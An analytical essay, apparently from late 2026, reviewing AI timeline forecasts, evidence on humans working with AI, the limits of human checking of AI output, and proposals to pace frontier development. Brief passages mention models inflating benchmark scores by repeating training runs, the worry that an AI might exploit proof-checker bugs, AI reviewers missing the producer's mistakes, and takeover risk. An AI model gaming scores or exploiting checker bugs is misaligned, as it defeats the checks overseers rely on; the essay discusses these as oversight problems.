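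Turning the answers into a single date takes further judgement. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities, so a sceptical minority can move the date a long way. If three out of five people give a milestone a 60% chance by 2040 and the other two give it 10%, the average is 40%. The combined date then falls after 2040, even though most of the group thinks the milestone will probably arrive by then.

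The year 2047 therefore means little by itself. The move from 2060 is better evidence, because both surveys asked the same question.

Some of the narrower predictions have already failed. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are long-standing open problems in mathematics. The 2023 respondents had expected AI to take 27 years to solve a problem of this kind, ten years longer than they expected it to take to install the wiring in a new house. They also named computer and mathematical jobs most often as among the last that could be automated. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for solving such a problem was still about 2054.

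### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes its revisions every few months, so readers can track how the same people's forecasts change. Its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group chose 2027 because it was their most likely single year, but their medians were later because they put most of the probability on the years after it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing.

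Since then the group has mostly forecast narrower milestones. AI reaches the "Automated Coder" milestone when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It reaches the superhuman AI researcher milestone when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The table shows how Kokotajlo's forecasts have changed.

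| When he made it | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Median 2028 | Unclear |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 | Unclear |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 | Unclear |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median November 2027 | As fast as technically feasible |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | As fast as technically feasible |
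| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

In December 2025, AI Futures Project's new model of AI progress, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. The date moved in significant part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

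In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to 75%. In the scenario, AI automates coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after the scenario was published. At 75% of the pace, this would take 28 months, until the middle of 2027.

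In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) incorporated METR's new set of tasks and several new models, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also thought that full coding automation would require an 80% success rate on tasks that take people three years, but he reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the time horizon would take a little over six months to grow from one year to three, so this judgement alone could account for a good part of the revision.

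In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of dating the Automated Coder, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their simplest version of the uplift method is:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at the time, a requirement of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The result is 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. If the uplift in August was 4, the average that Anthropic's staff had reported in the spring, 13 months remained. If it was 1.2, the top of the range in METR's latest trial with developers, almost three years remained, though METR thought the trial probably underestimated the uplift.

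The three authors had the same data and model, but their median forecasts for the arrival of the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland gave it a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

The AI Futures Project also clarified the assumptions behind its forecasts. Its documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for political and other non-technical delays, but some of the authors had been ignoring them. From August on, all the forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some of the movement in the authors' dates may therefore come from a change in what they were forecasting.

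### How the group arrived at 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's new date was more than two years earlier than the one he had given in August for a less demanding milestone. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. This second forecast also concerns takeoff speed, since it leaves less than a year between automating AI research and surpassing experts in virtually every other field.

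The authors used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend. If AI's research taste, its ability to choose good experiments, keeps improving in a straight line, it reaches the required level in July or September 2027, depending on how the authors treat uncertainty about their inputs. Extending the trend in Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does at various levels of automation gives late 2027. Extending the growth in labour uplift reported by staff gives the latest date, mid-2028.

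The authors also reason that each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index must recently have added more to the speed of software research than the point before it. If that effect keeps growing at the same rate and the staff reports are accurate, the date is December 2027. If AI made no meaningful difference a year ago, the date is July 2027, because the whole acceleration happened within twelve months, which makes the trend steeper. Finally, they cite a simple model of Davidson's in which superintelligence takes about a year if AI can set off an intelligence explosion through software alone. The case for the date depends on that condition.

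The earliest date comes from the group's own model, which simulates many futures under different assumptions about, for example, the difficulty of research. The group calculated from METR's findings that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. The group then kept only the simulations with the same speedup in November 2026, and in half of those a superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027.

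This date is earlier than the others mainly because automation can speed up progress further in the model, while most of the trend lines continue at their recent rate. In the surviving simulations, AI also tends to have matched a median researcher's taste by September. Adding the requirement that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May made the date later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in a typical surviving simulation.

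Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the model is roughly right, but METR's result is a reason to doubt the model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The filtered forecast therefore relies on a small and unusual fraction of the simulations. If the model's structure is wrong, those simulations share the error and may match November's figure for the wrong reasons.

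Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure in the model's parameters and structure. They describe this analysis as highly preliminary and could not reach strong conclusions. One clue is that they had lengthened their forecast in December 2025 partly because they expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated, and METR then found that this help was unexpectedly large.

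### Patel and Christiano

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel, 2026). He thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

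Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind more than anything else. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 one of them solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects models to improve similarly at AI research, because it also rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from different fields.

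Patel quotes an objection from Toby Ord, who argues that proof is only part of mathematics. AI is starting to automate proof, but Ord sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that they matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand something, and a proof may be valuable mostly for the theory it leads to. An AI company will use a training method that works even if nobody understands it.

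This is a good answer to Ord, but it doesn't remove the need for large experiments, as Patel's own example shows. He reports a researcher's argument that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier because many of the ideas behind it were already known, though inventions look easier in hindsight. But the transformer looks unimpressive in small models, so an AI that tested thousands of designs in tiny models might have discarded it.

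Paul Christiano, formerly the leading advocate of a gradual takeoff, now thinks a very fast one is quite possible. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

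On these odds, superintelligence will probably not arrive within the year. If it did, and world output then doubled in a single year, the takeoff would count as fast by the test Christiano proposed in 2018. He also gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance then, so he may have changed his mind more about when it could happen than about how likely it is.

### Later dates

A very different forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2047.

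This milestone is demanding. If AI surpassed such professionals in 99 out of 100 occupations by 2030 but needed until 2048 for the last, the answer would be 2048. A superhuman AI researcher, by contrast, has to excel in only one field. The panel also answered on the assumption that the milestone will come this century. Without that assumption, anyone who thinks it may take longer or never happen would give a later date.

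The gap between 2027 and 2050 is too wide for a few months of news to explain, though the institute did poll the panel in April and May, before that autumn's results in mathematics and METR's assessment of Anthropic. In an earlier round, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were predicting. The experts also disagreed a great deal. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half from each person's uncertainty.

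Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a later median date for full automation, 2040, because he doubts the feedback loop. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI will set off an explosion within three years using a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of outside data. He didn't think the evidence justified a higher figure. Kokotajlo, who took part in the same conversation, put the chance above 50%. Erdil still expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on a large online store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

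Mowshowitz's forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) falls between these two. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nobody had built something close to one by the end of 2028, but he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Interviews show more of the reasoning behind such disagreements. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously. Nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits and the rest of the industry.

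Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement. But 16 expressed doubts that progress would become explosive, for technical reasons such as limited compute or data, so at least 11 had such doubts and still considered the risk among the most serious.

Researchers at the frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with an idea that changes a field, partly because even experts can't recognise one in advance. A researcher with experience at a frontier company said that people there had seen one argument after another against further progress turn out to be false.

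Both groups have reasons to lean the way they do. Academics told Field and colleagues that criticism earns respect in academia and that talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crank. Companies attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and companies also need to impress investors. The interviews can't show how common either view is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. Field and colleagues found people to invite through a search for papers on self-improvement, personal recommendations and a training programme for AI safety researchers, so people who had never taken the subject seriously had little chance of being included.

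### Who was too slow, and by how much

In October, Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted for six months ahead usually took between six and 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
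|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
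| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd had expected faster progress than most of the panel on both tests, but progress was still much faster than he expected. In August 2025 he predicted that models would reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and they came within three points of that in about 13 months. He had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027.

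He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had accelerated in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so the same amount of improvement that takes a model from 2% to 4% may later take it from 10% to 20%. He had expected something closer to 12%.

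Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. But Todd may have been too optimistic in expecting the frontier companies' revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026.

### Does being too slow on benchmarks mean that human-level AI is near?

Judging by Todd's scores, the panel's dates of 2047 and 2050 are probably also much too late, but it is hard to say by how much. The median expert's date of 2050 is 24 years from 2026. If progress towards the panel's milestone is twice as fast as the expert assumed, the wait falls to 12 years and the date becomes 2038. Progress on FrontierMath was four or five times as fast as Todd had expected, and the same correction would move the panel's date to 2031 or 2032.

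The larger correction is harder to defend. The biggest errors in the table are in mathematics and programming, where automatic checking has made AI's progress unusually fast. Because these errors share a cause, they are closer to one surprise than to several independent ones. The forecast for AI's share of work was also too low, but by much less. The panel's milestone depends on the occupation where AI advances most slowly, and success in mathematics is weak evidence about that. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with work inside AI companies suggests that the gap between the two can be large even in AI research.

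Correcting dates in this way also assumes that forecasters misjudged only the speed of progress. They may have misjudged how much progress was needed too. Someone who thought in 2023 that AI would need a human-like mind to solve a famous open problem has since learned that it needs less. Other jobs may also need less than expected, or proving theorems may be a narrower skill than it seemed. Benchmark scores can't be used to tell which is true.

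There is also no reason to apply Todd's correction to every forecast. The AI Futures Project found in August that events had moved at 70 to 90% of the speed in AI 2027, so that scenario had been somewhat too fast. Todd reports that he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Forecasts like these should not be moved earlier because other people's were too slow, since they either never had that error or had already been corrected for it.

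The forecasts of 2027 have a different weakness. They rely heavily on METR's assessment, which Lifland and colleagues call the single biggest source of their change of mind. Their estimate that AI speeds up progress 1.7 times depends on METR's central estimate of the overall factor and on its guess about AI's share. With the same share but an overall factor of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the speedup from AI is only about 1.2 times. That is no more than their own figure for May, so there would have been little change to explain. An overall factor of 3, the high end, gives a speedup of about 2.1 times, in which case even 2027 might be too late.

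Several of the group's methods use figures from inside Anthropic, so they support one another less than the same number of independent methods would. If something unusual about that company made its recent progress look faster than it was, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason. Outsiders can't check this properly while most of the important evidence is redacted.

Some revisions depend on METR's assessment more than others. Patel cites it, but his argument from mathematics doesn't depend on it. He also cites OpenAI, where the researchers who used coding agents most went from spending about $1,000 a day on them in early summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Mowshowitz thinks many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, and asks whether they really needed three people from METR before they would believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting.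 If he is right, the new forecasts rest on more evidence than one report. But in that case the revisions cluster in November because that is when people started paying attention, and counting each one as further evidence would be a mistake.

Politics could also prevent a superhuman AI researcher from arriving in 2027. Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the forecasters with the best records on AI's abilities have done much worse on politics and culture. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was mostly right about technology but mostly wrong about the rest. Similarly, when the AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario, the largest error was in how much attention the public would pay to AI. China has also apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted. In setting its dates, the group assumes that nobody slows development down.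 If companies or governments do, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody would know whether the technical forecast had been right.

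## Can people keep up by using AI themselves?

If a superhuman AI researcher could arrive as early as 2027, people have little time to adapt. Much then depends on the third premise of the keep-up argument, that humans can use each advance in AI to raise their own abilities. AI often helps the people who use it, but because AI is improving too, the help must be large enough for them to keep up with it.

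### An algorithm in a brain

*Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, lukeprog's November 2011 LessWrong post, includes both the claim, which came from rwallace, and a reply. Rwallace compared AI with human evolution, arguing that humans left other species behind because useful genes mostly can't pass between species, whereas inventions pass easily between engineers.

Lukeprog answered that engineers can't take a powerful algorithm from an AI and install it in their own brains. He added that an AI improving itself might not share its discoveries.

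Rwallace's argument is a good reason to expect that no company will stay far ahead of the others. If one company finds a better training method, a rival can use it in its own AI. Both companies' AI systems then improve, but the people at both companies are no cleverer than before, so copying need not help people keep up with AI.

One commenter on the post doubted that brains can't be upgraded. An engineer could in principle replace a neuron with a circuit that does the same job, then improve the circuit. Nothing obvious rules this out, but it would need surgery and years of trials, while a company can install new software on its computers in an afternoon.

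The same commenter's more practical objection was that people don't need an algorithm inside their heads to benefit from it. Anyone does better on a vocabulary test with a dictionary, and a calculator makes an arithmetic test trivial. The commenter saw no reason this would stop being true when the tool is more intelligent than its user.

To find out whether people are keeping up with AI, we have to compare a person who has AI with the AI working alone. The dictionary example instead compares a person who has a tool with a person who doesn't. The person with the tool will probably continue to have an advantage, but that doesn't mean they are keeping up with the tool. Someone with a calculator easily beats someone without one at long division, but the calculator does all the dividing, and its owner has not kept up with it at arithmetic.

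### Human plus AI against AI alone

Chess players were among the first to compare people using computers with computers alone. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer, and in 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with computers of their own. A skilled operator could still add something to a chess program eight years after Deep Blue's victory. Since then the programs have become so strong that a person who overrules one in an ordinary game usually makes the position worse.

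*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of which asked people to choose between a few fixed options. On average, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 on Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

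The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI did, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's alone.

One of the studies they cite used the same design for several tasks, and the AI happened to be equally accurate on two of them:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
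| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A person who accepted every AI suggestion would have scored 73% on both tasks. On the hotel reviews, people's changes to the AI's answers introduced four more errors per hundred than they corrected. On the birds, the AI made 27 mistakes per hundred, and people corrected at least 17 of them. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at recognising when it is wrong. If so, that is a serious problem for the premise that people can keep up by using AI, because they could improve on its work only where they already knew something it didn't.

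Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covered only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results also included the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did 0.35 worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone.

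The second figure is less certain than the first because AI agents found and read the papers, and humans audited only 30 papers at each stage. Choosing whichever performer scored better also slightly favours the one working alone, since the better score is more likely to have benefited from luck. Still, the two analyses found the same pattern despite having almost no studies in common.

The experiments may also have tested a poor way for people and AI to work together. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI made a suggestion and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results, but the studies differed in too many other ways to show that the division was the cause. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of similar evidence, concludes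 that a person adds to a stronger AI only by contributing something complementary.

In AI research, people currently choose the questions and recognise dead ends, while AI writes the code and runs the experiments. When agents did all of this themselves, human researchers rejected the papers they produced, so people with AI are well ahead of AI alone on open-ended research.

People can keep up in the most demanding sense, matching AI's ability, as long as they are better than AI at some important part of the work. They still are in AI research, but no longer in chess. Once people lose that advantage, using AI does not seem to restore it. AI's speed could also leave people behind while they still have an advantage, since an AI that makes a thousand decisions in an hour may get further without a human partner who improves each one slightly but takes ten minutes to do so.

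### How much can people check?

People who can't match an AI might still be able to check its work. How much checking they can do depends on how long it takes. Suppose that checking a piece of work takes a share s of the human time that doing it once took, and that AI multiplies output by M. Checking everything then requires:

people needed = s × M × the original workforce

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and s is 0.1, so a result that used to take ten days to produce takes one day to check. If AI doubles the company's output, 20 of the researchers must spend their time checking. At ten times the output, all 100 must, and nobody is left to decide what to work on next. At fifty times, the company needs 500 people just to check results. The value of s is invented, but an M of 10 is not far-fetched, since Cotra's rough estimate of the labour uplift at Anthropic was also ten.

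A company whose 100 researchers produce fifty times their original output with AI could make the AI wait until people had checked every result. If checking was a tenth of the original work, Amdahl's law would then limit output to ten times the original level. Alternatively, the researchers could check one result in five and hope that the rest were similar. Sampling gives a good estimate of the average error rate, but it can easily miss a rare disaster. A single dangerous change among thousands would have an 80% chance of going unchecked.

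The remaining option is to let AI do most of the checking. If an AI reviewer settled nine results out of ten and passed the most doubtful one to a person, the 100 researchers could cope with a hundredfold increase in output. But they would never see the mistakes the reviewer missed, and a reviewer built from the same model that produced the results may miss the same mistakes that model did. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem, and recent AI systems have become harder to oversee.

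For people to keep checking everything, s has to fall as fast as M rises. But s could easily rise instead. As AI takes on harder research, people may take longer to understand the results, and a reader who knows less than the author will be slower to find flaws.

### Seventeen million lines in a day

In mathematics, s can be close to zero. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second for forty hours a week would take more than two years. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers certified it as correct within about a day.

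They did this without following the argument. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined the wording. Dozens of people compiled the proof and got the same result. Two programs confirmed that the proof's final theorem exactly matched the statement in Mathlib, and several independently written checkers checked every logical step. Sutherland (2026) logged his own checks on the day of the release in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and one of the independent checkers accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

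The human work in this process depends on the length of the statement, which is short. A proof ten times as long would have needed more computing but no more human judgement. Formal proof is therefore an exception to the arithmetic above. In August Anthropic had also checked a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem of about 13 million lines, most of them written by machine.

A program that checks proofs can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and some people wondered whether an AI might exploit one instead of writing a valid proof. Breitner has not seen an AI try this without being asked. But the possibility was one reason to want checkers that had themselves been formally proved correct, and he had just finished such a checker when Alpöge published. Volunteers could check the proof in a day because other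 people had spent years building Lean and Mathlib.

Most AI research has no check comparable to a proof checker, which needs an exact statement to compare the proof with. "This method will make our next model more useful" is not an exact statement, and neither is "this model will not deceive the people who rely on it". Even if someone found a precise version of the second statement, proving it would mean reasoning about an enormous neural network in situations nobody has thought of yet.

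Researchers therefore rely on experiments and scores. These are often quick to get in AI research, but a score is much weaker evidence than a proof. In Epoch AI's test, both models raised their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until one came out well, and a checker that looked only at the final scores would have accepted them.

Parts of AI research resemble the Riemann case. If an AI rewrites code to run faster, a computer can measure the speed, compare the outputs, and sometimes prove that the two programs are equivalent. But nobody has an exact test of whether a new model has the goals its developers intended, and this is where a mistake would matter most.

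People can keep up by checking AI's work wherever they can specify exactly what they want and a machine can test for it, even if AI is far smarter than they are. Elsewhere, they can keep up only while output grows modestly or while they have trustworthy AI reviewers. If output grew tenfold and checking each piece of work took a tenth of the time people once needed to produce it, checking would fill all their working time.

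### Deciding before the acceleration

AI can speed up only part of what institutions do. Suppose a law takes two years to pass, including six months of analysis and drafting. If AI did the analysis and drafting instantly, the law would still take a year and a half, because legislators would need as long as before to hold hearings, negotiate and vote.

Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare in advance and activate the preparations as evidence comes in. If AI progress became ten times as fast and a government only then began work on the eighteen-month law, AI would advance as much before the law passed as it would in fifteen years at today's rate. If the law already existed and officials needed five weeks to invoke it, that would fall to about one year.

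Governments could prepare by getting better information. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms are improving. Independent auditors could also work inside the companies, much as the American nuclear regulator stationed inspectors at power plants. Under other proposals, governments could use this information to limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, arrange with data centres to pause particular research workloads, and write emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control over AI.

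Safeguards would come too late if governments waited for proof that an acceleration had begun. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to put in place, and during its first year an accelerating loop looks much like a fading one. Preparing for an acceleration that never comes would do fairly little harm if the preparations consist of reporting rules and powers that go unused. Restricting research immediately would do much more, so it makes sense for governments to decide on the two separately.

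Most of these tools don't exist yet. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI progress deliberately. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Their request is more credible because they know the industry well and many would lose money from a slowdown. They asked for the option to slow down, but did not say when anyone should use it.

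### How much time a delay buys

Slow institutions could also keep up if AI development slowed down. Kahn (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after a security incident. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by the evening of the same day, although Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had rejected the idea two days earlier.

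On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical staff moved from making models more capable to alignment and related work. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days.

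In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, his colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimated the gain from a stronger measure, which would limit companies to using 15% of their compute to make AI more capable.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
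|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superhuman AI researcher | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Superhuman AI researcher | 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
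| 15% cap on compute for capabilities, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | 1 year |

In Lifland's model, the six-week postponement causes a delay of two or three days, mainly because Anthropic has postponed a training run without stopping its research. In the meantime, researchers can keep finding better methods, which will improve the model they train in January. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than his model suggests.

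A waiting period also delays research by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. During a 60-day wait, researchers do work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so they lose ten days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they lose 30. The loss recurs with each new generation and is largest when AI is contributing most to research, which fits Amodei's comparison of the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

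Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used a model from Lifland's group, so their agreement with Lifland adds little evidence. That model had also given a very low probability to the acceleration METR found in November, and its exact numbers are unreliable. Its ranking of the measures is more credible because it follows from how much research each measure allows to continue.

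Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). He is describing what Anthropic gives up to its competitors, which can be large even if the world gains only a few days of extra time. If those competitors continue at full speed, the world's most advanced AI may not arrive any later. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) about the summer's temporary slowdowns. He wanted all frontier companies to pace themselves predictably and verifiably, and to spend the extra time on preventive controls, which he thought were still missing.

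The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of a runaway from the level of ability he fears. Six 14-day waits add up to twelve weeks, but the calculation above suggests that the actual time lost would be less.

### The case against slowing down

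Amodei thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers did not slow down, that lead is roughly the longest delay the United States could accept without falling behind. All the waiting periods in the table fit within the lead, but a cap that delayed development by a year would use it up.

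Lifland agrees that the lead is short but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so any slowdown must include China, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States and China negotiate. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the lead is big enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. The argument about China is therefore a strong objection to a long slowdown by one country, but a weak objection to a few months of delay or an agreement that both sides can verify.

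Delay also harms people who would have benefited from AI sooner. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and warn that governments could abuse a power to slow research, for example by restricting every company except a favoured one. The investor David Sacks has ridiculed Amodei's proposals as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That rebuts the claim that regulation would ruin the industry, but doesn't remove the danger of favouritism. This danger is a reason to write the rules before anyone knows which company they will hurt.

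Others doubt that the companies mean it. In June, when Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing down, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The company has since postponed a training run and reassigned staff, which is some evidence against his view, but a gain of two or three days is too small to refute it.

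Institutions can respond in time if they have made the slow decisions beforehand or if developers leave them enough time to make them. They now have few of the powers that Chan and colleagues recommend, and voluntary delays have given them days or weeks. A mandatory waiting period might add a few months, which would be enough time to use an existing law but rarely enough to pass a new one.
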